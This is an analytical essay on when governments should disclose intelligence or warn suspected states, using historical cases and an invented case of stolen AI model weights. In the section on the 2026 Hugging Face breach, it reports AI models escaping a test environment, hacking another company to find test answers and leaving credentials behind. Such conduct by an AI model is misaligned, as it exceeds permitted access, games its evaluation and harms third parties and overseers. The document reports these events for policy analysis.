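The investigators doubted that anyone had broken the newer code, partly because the published telegram was dated 19 January, not 16 January. Publishing the Mexico copy had made this mistake likely. They thought it improbable that anyone had broken the older code, because the published text had no gaps, even in a name like Arizona, which took four code groups. They also assumed that an enemy who could read that code would have published other embarrassing messages sent in it. Robert Lansing, the US secretary of state, had told the Senate that saying more might endanger lives, and the investigators took this as a sign of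 treason. They decided that a traitor had most likely leaked the text.

The cover worked, but it didn't send the investigators where Hall had meant it to. They largely accepted that Mexico was not to blame, because a later telegram to the same embassy, which ordered immediate talks on the alliance, had never become public. Instead they looked at the embassy in Washington and wrongly suspected the twelve officials who had access to the filing cabinet that held the deciphered message. An investigator can reason sensibly from what an opponent has and hasn't published and still reach the wrong conclusion, and a government that sends a carefully edited warning can't control what that conclusion will be.

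The American article judges that the United States would very probably have entered the war anyway as its losses at sea mounted, so Britain's gain from using the telegram was an earlier American entry. Britain lost little by using it. According to *The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram*, Hall had hidden the source from both Germany and the United States to keep access to both countries' diplomatic traffic, and the German report shows that the investigators did not find it. We know this only because their report survives, and historians rarely have the target's own investigation.

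### The rule for Ultra

In the Second World War the Allies turned this sort of improvisation into a standing rule. Ultra was their name for intelligence from breaking high-level enemy ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. Commanders who received it were not supposed to act on it unless the enemy could plausibly attribute the action to another source. If a decrypt gave the route of a supply convoy bound for North Africa, for example, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft where the convoy's crews would see it, then attack. A commander without a plausible cover story might have to let a target go.

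A government reporting stolen weights could follow the same rule fairly easily. In the invented case of states A and B, the laboratory's logs could serve as the Western Union copy. If A's intercept had come first, its intelligence service could have suggested that the laboratory check its large transfers from early March. The laboratory would then have found the evidence in its own records, and A could have written to B about the logs alone, giving B little reason to suspect an intercept. This would fail if the message included anything the logs couldn't show, such as the name of the unit.

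A could not afford to wait for weeks, though, as Hall did.

A false explanation, unlike an incomplete one, also risks discrediting later messages if it is discovered. The British deceived the Americans as well as the Germans, and could do so because they needed the Americans to believe them only once. A channel for AI incidents is supposed to carry many messages. If Beijing found that Washington had invented the basis for one of them, it would have good reason to doubt the next, even a true report that an American model had escaped by accident. Wilson's statement about the telegram is a better model because it was accurate, though incomplete.

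### Cuba, 1962

In other cases governments have deliberately disclosed their intelligence. Harrington and others often start with the Cuban missile crisis. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972), from the CIA's internal journal, describes how senior officers took the evidence to the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. With President Kennedy's approval, Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, then showed the photographs publicly to the Security Council.

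Carnegie and Carson say the disclosure enormously increased support for Kennedy at home. It also showed that Moscow had broken a pledge not to put offensive weapons in the Americas. It gave away less about American surveillance because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 in 1960 and already knew what the aircraft could do. Harrington thinks this probably made Kennedy's decision easier.

The United States and Britain also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for them, and they kept his role secret. Soviet officers arrested him on 22 October, three days before Stevenson presented the photographs at the United Nations, so the photographs can't have led them to him. The Soviet Union executed him in May 1963.

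The main evidence of damage is in two CIA memoranda from March 1963. The one dated 13 March predicted that the Soviets would learn what mistakes to avoid, and complained that US intelligence had been "goaded" into revealing its workings, from collection to its part in policy decisions. On 29 March the director circulated a damage assessment, commenting that it reached "the obvious conclusion" that the disclosures had impaired American collection. This case is better documented than most because the memoranda were written at the time and came from the top of the agency.

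It's less clear which disclosures did the harm. On 6 February 1963, well after the Soviet missiles had left, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's department gave a televised briefing on Cuba. Officials showed dozens of reconnaissance photographs and charts, according to Realtime1960s' *Robert S. McNamara Program on Soviet Weapons in Cuba*. They were answering critics in Congress who thought the administration was playing down the Soviet threat. Coleman's *Robert McNamara's Special Briefing on Cuba* calls the level of detail unprecedented.

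"Goaded" fits that briefing well, but not Stevenson's presentation. The memoranda therefore probably cover damage from disclosures made to win an argument in Washington as well as from those made to confront Moscow, and the Washington disclosures may well have done more damage. The memoranda also come from the service whose methods were exposed, and the first one contains predictions of harm but no example of anything that had already stopped working.

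### Berlin, 1986

The American disclosure after the Berlin bombing of 1986 was riskier, because it concerned messages that Libya believed to be private. On 5 April a bomb at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killed two of them and a Turkish woman, and injured more than 200 other people. Nine days later American aircraft bombed Libya, and President Ronald Reagan explained why on television.

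The Reagan Library's text of the speech gives the dates and contents of Libyan messages. Reagan said that on 25 March Tripoli ordered its mission in East Berlin to attack Americans and cause as many casualties as possible. On 4 April the mission told Tripoli that the attack would take place the next morning, and the following day it reported success. With these details, Libya's security officers could look up the messages in their own files and see which line the Americans had been reading.

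Reagan gained a strong public case for the raid. The National Security Agency had suspected that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew of the attack and condoned it. East German files that the Americans obtained after the Cold War confirmed this, according to an official history of the agency released by the National Archives. So any American request that East Germany restrain the Libyans would have gone to a government whose secret police already accepted the plan.

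The speech had limited power to persuade. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that France had refused to let the bombers cross its territory, forcing them to take a much longer route. Reagan also complained that Libya had ignored "our repeated warnings". He used the intercepts to justify punishing Libya after those warnings had failed.

The damage to US intelligence on Libya is poorly documented. Libya is commonly said to have changed its codes, but the National Security Agency could reportedly still break some Libyan systems in the late 1980s. Reagan's speech probably posed a greater risk to intelligence on other countries. Libya used encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned, as journalists revealed in 2020. Dozens of other governments were also customers, including Iran, which reportedly became suspicious after the speech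 but took no action for about six years.

### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States warned Russia privately and then publicly. In early November 2021, President Joe Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow. Burns told senior Russian officials, and President Vladimir Putin by telephone, that Washington knew Russia was preparing to invade and that the consequences would be severe. Because the warning was private, Putin could still have called off the plan without appearing to back down. He also had more than three months before the invasion to look for whoever or whatever had revealed it.

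The public disclosures began in December, when American officials released satellite images and an estimate of about 175,000 Russian troops. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* (Marleku, 2025) describes the disclosures that followed. In January, American officials said Russia was preparing staged attacks as a pretext for war, and Britain said Moscow planned to install a friendly government in Kyiv. In February, American officials described a Russian plan to make a fake video of a Ukrainian attack.

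Marleku finds that the disclosures were highly effective against Russian disinformation and brought the Western allies closer together, though Germany and France were sceptical at first, partly because of the false American claims about Iraq. The disclosures did not prevent the invasion. He compares the case qualitatively with the Iraq War and Israel's war with Hamas, a method that can't really separate the effect of the disclosures from that of the invasion itself. Harrington, who wrote days after the war began, thought it impossible to tell whether the disclosures had been critical in uniting the allies. He also pointed out that if the fake video never appeared, nobody could say whether the intelligence had been wrong or the publicity had led Russia to drop the plan.

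No public evidence shows that the United States or Britain lost a source through these disclosures, but this alone proves little because they would be unlikely to announce such a loss. Better evidence is that the two governments were still producing new details of Russian plans in January and February, after Burns's visit and the December releases. Whatever Moscow did to protect its secrets in those months, it didn't cut off their intelligence entirely.

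Officials also gave away little by describing the Russian build-up, because commercial satellites were already showing it. The public lacked evidence of Putin's intentions, and such evidence usually comes from sources that are easier to lose. Similarly, when model weights are stolen, the servers involved are easier to find than proof of who ordered the theft.

Harrington identifies another risk, within the government itself. If intelligence officers fear that policymakers will publish their best material, they may share it with fewer people. The president would still see it, but the lower-level officials who do most of the work might not. In an AI case, these could include the technical specialists the government needs to judge how dangerous a stolen model is.

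### Do services overvalue their sources?

Critics of official secrecy argue that intelligence services put too much weight on keeping a source and too little on using it. There is good reason to expect this bias, because the service that runs a source suffers directly from losing it, while the benefits of disclosure go mostly to diplomats, companies and the public. The loss is also easier to describe than the benefits. The CIA could list what it had revealed about Cuba, but nobody could say how much the photographs had contributed to the Soviet withdrawal.

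Services may also exaggerate the loss by forgetting that sources don't last and can sometimes be replaced. Suppose A's intercept produces one useful report a month and has a 5 per cent chance each month of ending for unrelated reasons. It would produce 20 more reports on average. If a warning ends that access and A can never replace it, A loses all 20. If regaining similar access takes six months, A loses only the reports it would have received in that time, about five on average. These numbers are invented, but an assessment that leaves out replacement could overstate the loss several times over.

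The historical cases seem to support the critics, since the public record shows none in which disclosure left the service responsible unable to keep watching its target. But this evidence is limited, because governments disclose mostly when they expect it to do little harm, and they keep their worst losses secret.

 The cases are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if disclosure became routine.

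The best argument for secrecy is that one source often serves many purposes. An official handling a crisis sees what the source reveals about that crisis, while the service also knows what else it provides. Room 40's methods were worth far more to Britain than one telegram, and Crypto AG's machines covered far more than Libya. Some sources are also lost permanently. A service can't replace an executed informant in six months, and other potential informants will notice the execution.

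A can also use a source's intelligence without telling B anything. It can strengthen the laboratory's defences, warn its allies and watch the stolen copy. The critics' argument is strongest when only B can act, as when the copy is on servers in B that no one else can reach. Even then, A can usually base its request on the logs and server addresses. Withholding the rest may make A's claims somewhat less credible, as happened when the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures.

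The intercept would persuade only officials in B who didn't already know about the theft. If B's leaders almost certainly approved the operation, A's service would therefore be right to resist using the intercept. The service's case for silence is weaker if the leaders may not know about the operation and would stop it if they did.

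## What if the suspected state did not do it?

Investigators can't count on an intercept like the one in the invented case. A government usually has to decide whether to warn its suspect while the evidence still fits several culprits. A gang may have worked from the suspected state's territory, or a third country may have planted the clues. An AI system may even have acted without anyone's orders. If the suspected state is innocent, its help may be the government's best chance of finding whoever is responsible.

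### From the machine to the government

Attributing an attack involves establishing which machine it came from, who was operating that machine, which organisation that person worked for, and whether a government ordered the operation. Each step is usually harder than the one before, so an investigator can be sure which machine was used and still be guessing whether a government gave the order.

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) group such questions into three layers. The technical layer covers how the intrusion worked. At the operational layer, investigators combine the technical traces with other information to profile the attacker. The strategic layer covers who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow towards the strategic layer because the answers there depend less on traces in computers and more on judgment. For example, investigators can rarely infer a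 motive from malicious code.

Other kinds of intelligence can help with the harder questions. In 1998 American investigators discovered that foreign spies had been taking data from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a case called Moonlight Maze. They started with digital traces and added intercepts and human sources. They also checked old overhead photographs of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider search let them attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

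One careless person can also connect a machine to an organisation. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration records to link "cpyy", a name that appeared in several break-ins, to Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder named "office", with pictures of military hats and recognisable buildings that led the researcher to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. This is good evidence about the operator and his employer. It doesn't directly show who ordered the break-ins, although army units seldom choose their own targets.

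Prejudice can do the most harm at the last step, when investigators decide whether a state directed the attackers. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few Shia activists inside Saudi Arabia carried out the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The investigators might assume, without evidence, that Iran had directed the activists.

### What a stated confidence level means

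Governments often say that they attribute an attack "with high confidence". In American intelligence reports, the confidence level describes how good the evidence is, including how many independent sources there are and how much the analysts had to assume. High confidence doesn't mean certainty. Words such as "likely" describe how probable the conclusion is. An analyst can therefore be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a "very likely" conclusion that depends on one untested informant.

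A confidence level also applies only to the statement it accompanies. A government could have high confidence that stolen files went to servers in B and low confidence about who controls those servers. Rid and Buchanan argue that stating such limits openly makes an attribution more credible. A warning that states them would let an innocent B act without admitting anything, but it would also show a guilty B how weak A's case was.

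### Iraq and three teenagers

In February 1998 the United States was sending forces to the Persian Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq, which had barred United Nations weapons inspectors from several sites. That month intruders broke into at least 11 Defense Department computer systems. The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that has published documents from the case, describes how Iraq came under suspicion. The systems were unclassified, but the military relied on them for logistics and administration when it deployed troops. The intruders had also passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq.

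Deputy defense secretary John Hamre warned President Bill Clinton that a cyber war might be starting and that Iraq might be behind it, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) reported that other officials had no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the Gulf deployment. *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer* (Carlin, 1998) listed mischievous teenagers first among the possible culprits and Iraqi president Saddam Hussein further down.

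After about three weeks, investigators traced the intrusions, which they called Solar Sunrise, to two teenage boys in Cloverdale, California, and an older teenager in Israel who was guiding them.

The investigators were right that the traffic passed through the Emirates, but it was a mistake to treat a machine's location as evidence about a government, especially when everyone was already thinking about Iraq. A private warning to Baghdad would not have stopped two boys in California. It would also have told Iraq, just before a possible war, that outsiders could get into the computers behind the American deployment. It would have been better to ask the Emirates for help, because Emirnet might have had records of where the traffic came from.

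### Planted signs of North Korea

Solar Sunrise misled investigators by coincidence, but the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, was designed to mislead them. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) describes how malware called Olympic Destroyer shut down display screens and Wi-Fi before the opening ceremony and took the official website offline, which left visitors unable to print their tickets. Within days, researchers had found features in the malware that they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO.

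The best clue to who wrote the Olympic Destroyer malware pointed to North Korea. Programming tools leave a hidden record in the files they produce, which can help identify the author. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the one in malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. It matched no other file the company knew of, Security Affairs reported.

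But other evidence didn't fit, so Kaspersky's researchers compared the record with the rest of the file and found that it didn't match the program it was in. On Securelist, the company's research site, they concluded that the malware's creators had deliberately copied the record from a Lazarus program. This made the attack a false flag, an operation made to look like someone else's work. Kaspersky also found signs of a group widely believed to work for Russia, and another firm, Intezer, found links to Chinese code, SecurityWeek reported. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

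A perfect match would be very unlikely by chance, but a forger would try to produce one. A clue is worth less if a forger could easily copy it. Security firms publish indicators to help defenders, such as the 3,000 Mandiant released on APT1, but forgers can also use them to learn what to copy.

Accusing North Korea could have done damage in 2018, because North and South Korean athletes marched together at the opening ceremony of that year's Winter Olympics. Whoever planted the fingerprint may have wanted to cause a quarrel between the two countries. A private enquiry would have done less harm if the suspicion was wrong.

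### What AI changes

Many of the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe come from human habits. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers whose hacking infrastructure was inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with office hours in Shanghai. Other hackers have revealed themselves through slang, typing mistakes or an old email address. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can work at any hour and write fluently in many languages. An operator who delegates the work to an agent leaves fewer traces of their own habits, and could tell the agent to imitate another group's. Rid and Buchanan already thought working hours and language were easy to fake, and agents should make faking them easier.

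The difficulty of an attack has also become a less reliable clue to who carried it out. Rid and Buchanan argued that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, needed knowledge and testing facilities that few governments, and probably nobody else, had. Such facilities are still hard to get, but a small group with a strong AI model may now be able to do much of the work that once suggested a large state agency.

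AI doesn't remove every clue, since an agent still needs servers, accounts and passwords. AI also helps investigators. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company learned what the intruder had done, but it still didn't know who was responsible.

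### An attack that nobody ordered

The intrusion lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July and reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It said an autonomous AI agent had run the whole operation, but it didn't know which model the agent used. *What happened*, a newsletter account by attacksurfaceai, notes that the attacker's location and purpose were also unknown that day.

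The attack came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI didn't know that either. It had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped from the test environment and, though nobody had told them to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates on which each company learned what had happened. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their tests. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had saved, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in and had found the name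 of an OpenAI system in its records. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report that the companies first communicated on 20 July. Reuters' sources may not have counted an earlier, routine customer enquiry. Either way, the companies did not match their evidence until 20 July.

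A government can't warn another country about an incident that its own companies haven't reported to it, and the law may not have required OpenAI to tell any government that its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face. Three of the four kinds of incident in the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois require actual harm, such as injuries or very large financial losses (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that this case met every condition. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*), but it is less clear when it first heard. The FBI declined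 to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, it would have had good reasons to suspect the American government. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the intruder was looking through cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Investigators usually associate thefts of easily sold data with criminals and thefts of strategic information with intelligence agencies. The company would then have found in its records a system belonging to an American AI developer that sells its services to the US government. Few investigators would have considered that the system was cheating on a test, so they could have identified the machine and the organisation correctly and still wrongly concluded that Washington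 had ordered the attack.

Suppose Beijing had asked Washington on 17 July whether the United States was responsible for the incident. American officials would probably have denied it in good faith, and OpenAI would have supported them. Four days later, OpenAI's announcement would have made the denial look like a lie. A message naming the OpenAI system would have been more useful, because OpenAI could have checked its tests at once. OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

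Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also broke into real systems during testing, Axios reported. Where a model was made is a poor guide to who is using it. Hugging Face, an American company, used an open Chinese model to analyse the attack by American AI after American models refused to handle the malicious code. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) warns against sorting models into good and bad by country of origin, and that advice applies equally to attribution.

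### The odds in the invented case

On 20 March in the invented case, A has the server match that points to B but not yet the intercept. Its analysts consider three possible culprits: B's government, criminals or contractors in B, and a third state that wants B to take the blame.

To apply Bayes' rule to all three, they multiply each culprit's starting probability by the chance of seeing this evidence if that culprit were guilty. They then divide each result by their total so the final probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The figures here are invented. The match is most likely if B's government is guilty, but contractors sometimes share servers with a state, and a third state could imitate or hijack them.

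| Culprit | Starting probability | Chance of the server match | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's government | 60% | 0.8 | 0.480 | 77% |
| Criminals or contractors in B | 25% | 0.4 | 0.100 | 16% |
| A third state | 15% | 0.3 | 0.045 | 7% |

A now has good reason to suspect B's government, but there is still a 23 per cent chance that somebody else did it, and most of the chance of containment comes from those cases. Suppose a warning would have a 50 per cent chance of leading to the copy's recovery if criminals in B had it, and a 30 per cent chance if a third state was using servers in B. If B's government was the thief, the chance might be 2 per cent, since one part of the government could overrule another. The overall chance of recovery is then about 12 per cent, and about 10 of those 12 points come from the cases in which B's government is innocent.

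If A had a 50 per cent chance of intercepting such a conversation when B's government was guilty, and a 2 per cent chance when it was not, the intercept would raise the probability of guilt from 77 to about 99 per cent. The chance that a warning would recover the copy would fall to between 2 and 3 per cent. Officials naturally want proof before they approach a rival, but a government they have proved guilty is much less likely to help. A request for help is most useful early, while A is still unsure and can honestly say so.

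The result also depends on how easily someone could have faked the evidence. If a third state could copy B's usual servers so well that the match had a 0.8 chance under that explanation too, the final probabilities would be 69, 14 and 17 per cent, and the third state's share would more than double. A would also be mistakenly counting the same clue twice if its analysts had started at 60 per cent partly because they had already heard about the servers.

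Bayes' rule can't identify a culprit that nobody has thought of, because a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Before July 2026, many analysts would have left out an AI agent that escaped from a company's test. Such an agent is an unlikely culprit for the theft in the invented case, because it would have little reason to use the servers from B's earlier break-ins. It would deserve a higher probability if an AI system had attacked A's networks and taken nothing of obvious value.

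### Do governments shelter the culprits?

All this may be too generous to B, because criminals and contractors there may not be independent of its government. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper on how states delegate cyber attacks, starts from the problem that a government can hide its role by using non-state hackers. Even a government that had no part in the theft might protect the thieves because they had been useful before, and so respond to a warning much as a guilty government would.

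In 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and protecting criminal hackers who stole data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. The United States had already asked for the arrest of one of the hackers, Alexsey Belan. The officers belonged to the FSB unit that served as the FBI's contact in Moscow on cybercrime. If the United States had warned Russia about the theft through the normal channel, the warning would have gone to the accused officers or their colleagues.

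The objection makes a warning less valuable, but not worthless. If B protected half of the criminals and contractors, and a warning about a theft by one of them was as useless as a warning about B's own theft, the chance of recovering the copy would fall from about 12 to about 8 per cent. *Honing Cyber Attribution* also aims to correct for false positives, in which investigators wrongly conclude that a state was involved. A government that treats every hacker in B as an agent of B would make that mistake often, and would never ask B for help, even when it was available.

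The protection a government gives a criminal gang usually has limits too. A government may tolerate a gang that robs foreigners, but a model that is very good at finding software flaws could also be used against B's own banks and ministries. B would therefore have a strong reason to take the model away from the gang.

If A's warning told an innocent B where to find the stolen weights, B could seize the servers, report success and quietly make a copy. The model would have passed from criminals to a rival state, and A would have no reliable way to check that B had deleted the files. When the stolen model is valuable, this seems a more serious danger than B sheltering the thieves, because it exists even if B had no connection with them. The danger is smaller with an AI-run attack, where A mainly wants B to stop a system that is already running.

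## What happens when a government asks the suspect for help?

The mildest way to approach a suspected state is to ask for its help. In the invented case, A could tell B that someone broke into a laboratory through servers in B, ask B's police to preserve the records and look for the intruder, and say nothing about B's government. Police forces often send each other requests like this, so B can agree without admitting anything. States have also accepted non-binding United Nations norms that they should answer reasonable requests.

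Asking B for help can produce evidence that A can't get by itself. An internet provider's logs may show who controlled a server and where the stolen files went, but many providers delete their logs within months. B's police can also make arrests. In January 2022 Russia's FSB detained 14 suspected members of REvil, a gang that held companies' data to ransom, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Cooperation on the case broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Even a guilty government may help by mistake if the agency that receives the request doesn't know what another agency has done.

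Asking for help also alerts anyone in B who wants to hide something. They can delete the records, or tell the intruders which servers to abandon. B can reply that it needs proof before it acts, which may be honest or may be a guilty government's way of finding out what A knows. American officials argued over these risks in 1999, before they asked Russia for help with the largest series of break-ins they had yet seen.

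### The break-ins called Moonlight Maze

These were the Moonlight Maze break-ins, which Rid and Buchanan use as an example of successful attribution. The earliest known break-in was to a computer in a robotics laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines. In October 1996 intruders used it to probe more than 1,300 other sites in ten hours, according to Westword's *Red Alert*, which draws on Rid's interviews and the documents he obtained. Investigators did not connect the break-ins until 1998, after suspicious file transfers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. By then the intruders had taken large amounts of unclassified but sensitive research from military and university networks.

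The intruders hid their location by working through other people's computers, including one at a public library in Colorado and a server in London called HRTest. The investigators left both running and watched. HRTest recorded the intruders' every keystroke for about six months, according to Securelist's *Penquin's Moonlit Maze*, an analysis of the old server by Kaspersky and researchers at King's College London. *Net espionage stirs Cold-War tensions* (Bridis, 2001) reported that the trail led to three commercial internet providers in Moscow. The intruders had also worked on 25 December 1998 but not on 7 and 8 January, around Orthodox Christmas. This evidence pointed to people in Russia but didn't show who employed them.

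Bob Gourley ran intelligence for the Pentagon's new task force on network defence. In the Spyscape podcast *Moonlight Maze*, he recalled that the Defense Department opposed asking Russia for help because it would "show your hand completely" to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, wanted to ask because its investigators were treating the break-ins as a crime and needed evidence from Moscow to prosecute anyone.

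A Russian-language website had published an article attacking President Boris Yeltsin's daughter, and Russia's interior ministry, the MVD, found that a computer in California hosted it. According to Westword, the FBI gave the MVD the records it wanted and, in return, asked for help with five intrusions, but did not reveal how large the investigation was.

### What the documents record

The written record is limited. In 2008, the FBI destroyed almost all the data from the investigation, according to Malicious Life, a podcast on the history of hacking, and censors blacked out many of the names in the surviving memos.

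In a memo of 7 April 1999, the FBI (1999) reported that it had presented the five intrusions to visitors in Washington and formally asked for help. The visitors "pledged the aggressive investigative support" of an organisation whose name the censors removed. The FBI hosted them for most of a week, according to the copy at the National Security Archive. Six Americans then flew to Moscow on a trip that began there on 3 April. Three were from the FBI, two from the Defense Department and one from NASA, and their stated aim was to identify the intruders so that prosecutors could charge them.

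The travel plan of 31 March, in the FBI's *Moonlight Maze* (1999), names the MVD as the team's partner. The team expected to leave on 10 April if it had finished its work with the MVD. A second FBI memo, also titled *Moonlight Maze* (1999) but dated 8 July, refers to interview results that the bureau's Moscow office reported on 28 June. Some enquiries therefore continued after the trip, but the censored text hides who was interviewed and what they said.

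The legible parts of these memos don't mention a sudden end to Russian cooperation. The FBI wrote the 7 April memo while the team was still in Moscow, so that memo could hardly have described how the trip turned out.

### What participants remember

The story of the sudden end comes from people involved in the investigation. In Westword's version, an MVD general gave the Americans dinner on their first night. The next day the Americans visited Cityline, one of the providers they had traced the attacks to, and discovered that it also served the Russian government. Their hosts then refused to take them to the other providers and took them sightseeing for the rest of the trip.

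Gourley, who had stayed in Washington, gave much the same account second hand. He remembered one day of cooperation in a four-day trip, though the travel plan allowed a week. The podcast's narrator adds that a Russian general arrived with folders of logs. One of the Americans, worried that the logs were planted, asked to see a date on which he remembered an intrusion, and the entry was there. Logs from a Moscow provider could confirm that the intruders had passed through Moscow without showing who had sent them, so the narrator goes too far in calling the folders effectively a full confession. A police general who thought he was helping with an ordinary crime also would not have meant to confess on behalf of the state.

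According to Westword, an internal report written after the trip suggested that the operation was so secret that the MVD hadn't known about it. Gourley believed this too, and thought the ministry stopped helping when it learned that the GRU was responsible. This explanation is plausible and fits the timing well. But NATO had begun bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March despite angry Russian objections, which gave any senior official in Moscow who heard about the visit an obvious reason to end it. An innocent government might also have objected to foreign agents examining a provider that carried its own traffic.

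### How the intruders behaved afterwards

Gourley said that the Russian activity stopped briefly after the trip, then came back much quieter and harder to find. The trip may not have been the cause, because ABC News had reported the investigation on 4 March, a month before the team arrived. Securelist found that the intruders abandoned HRTest in early March because of the publicity. The Americans had therefore lost one of their best views of the operation before they left for Moscow. Securelist also says that after the break-ins became public, the same intruders developed a more advanced set of tools, which American investigators called Storm Cloud.

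The accounts disagree about whether the hacking paused. Malicious Life says it stopped when the intruders learned from the press that the Americans had noticed, but an FBI memo quoted by Westword says the intrusions continued despite the ABC story. Perhaps the intruders dropped the relays they thought were exposed and kept working through others. The evidence doesn't show what, if anything, the request told them that they hadn't already learned from television.

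The visit soon became public too, with sources confirming it to the trade press by September, according to Nextgov's *Russia hacking stories refuted* (1999). In October, six months after American agents had visited Cityline, the government had still not publicly accused anyone. That month the FBI's Michael Vatis told a U.S. Senate hearing that the investigation had lasted more than a year, but he would not discuss in public whether the intruders had reached classified systems. He said only that the intrusions "appear to originate in Russia", according to *Networks Attack from Russia?* (1999).

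Russia's foreign intelligence service answered anyway through its spokesman, Boris Labusov. He said in Reuters' *Russia Spies? 'We Know Nothing'* (1999) that Russian spies were too clever to work directly from Moscow. He suggested that the intruders could have been amateurs, or agents of a third country working from Moscow to avoid detection. Either a guilty or an innocent service could have said this, so his answer was almost useless as evidence.

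Later requests produced even less. In November a National Security Agency official complained that the Russians "haven't been fully forthcoming", according to Reuters' *Moscow Said To Withhold Full Help On Cyber-Blitz* (1999). The following year the State Department delivered a demarche, a formal diplomatic protest or request, listing the telephone numbers from which the attacks seemed to come. Moscow replied that the numbers were out of use and denied knowing anything about the attacks. Bridis reported that in April 2001 intruders were still copying Pentagon documents, and officials still weren't certain whether the intruders worked for a government.

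The 1999 request was probably still worth making. It led to no known arrests, but the Americans got inside one of the Moscow providers and saw their hosts' behaviour change afterwards. In return, they gave details of five intrusions, when the press had already revealed much of the rest. Gourley may have been right that the GRU could infer more from the visit than the FBI intended, but the clearest loss, HRTest, came from the leak.

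The case also suggests how to prepare. After the trip, Gourley's team rushed to fix known security flaws and buy encryption equipment because it assumed that the GRU now knew what the Americans could see. It would have been safer to do this before the trip. The police in the suspected state may help for only a day, so the visitors should start with the records they need most.

### Estonia's request to Russia, 2007

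In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, its capital. Riots followed, and for about three weeks floods of internet traffic disrupted the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers. On 10 May Estonian prosecutors asked Russia to help identify people on its territory who had taken part, under a legal assistance treaty the two countries had signed in 1993. Russia refused in late June, saying the treaty didn't cover the steps Estonia wanted. The Estonian prosecutors insisted that it did.

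Estonia risked little by asking. Anyone attacking a website this way knows that the victim can see the traffic, and the prosecutors had no secret source to protect. But without Russian help, they made almost no progress. An Estonian court convicted one person, a student living in Estonia, and fined him for attacking the website of the prime minister's party.

Russia's refusal would fit an attack that the Kremlin had organised, but it would fit equally well if volunteers had carried out the attack and the Kremlin didn't want to hand them over to a country with which it was quarrelling. In September 2007 Estonia's defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, conceded that he could not say for certain that the Russian government had directed the attacks. In 2009 an activist in Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, said that he and some friends had taken part.

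Estonia had also made a refusal more likely. On 1 May, nine days before the request, Foreign Minister Urmas Paet said publicly that some of the attacks came from computers belonging to Russian government bodies, including the president's administration. The request was neutral in form, but Russia could hardly help the prosecutors without helping to test an accusation against itself.

### North Korea's offer to investigate, 2014

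After the attack on Sony Pictures, the suspect, North Korea, proposed working together and the US government refused. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at the film studio and published its emails and unreleased films. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. On 19 December the FBI announced that North Korea's government was responsible.

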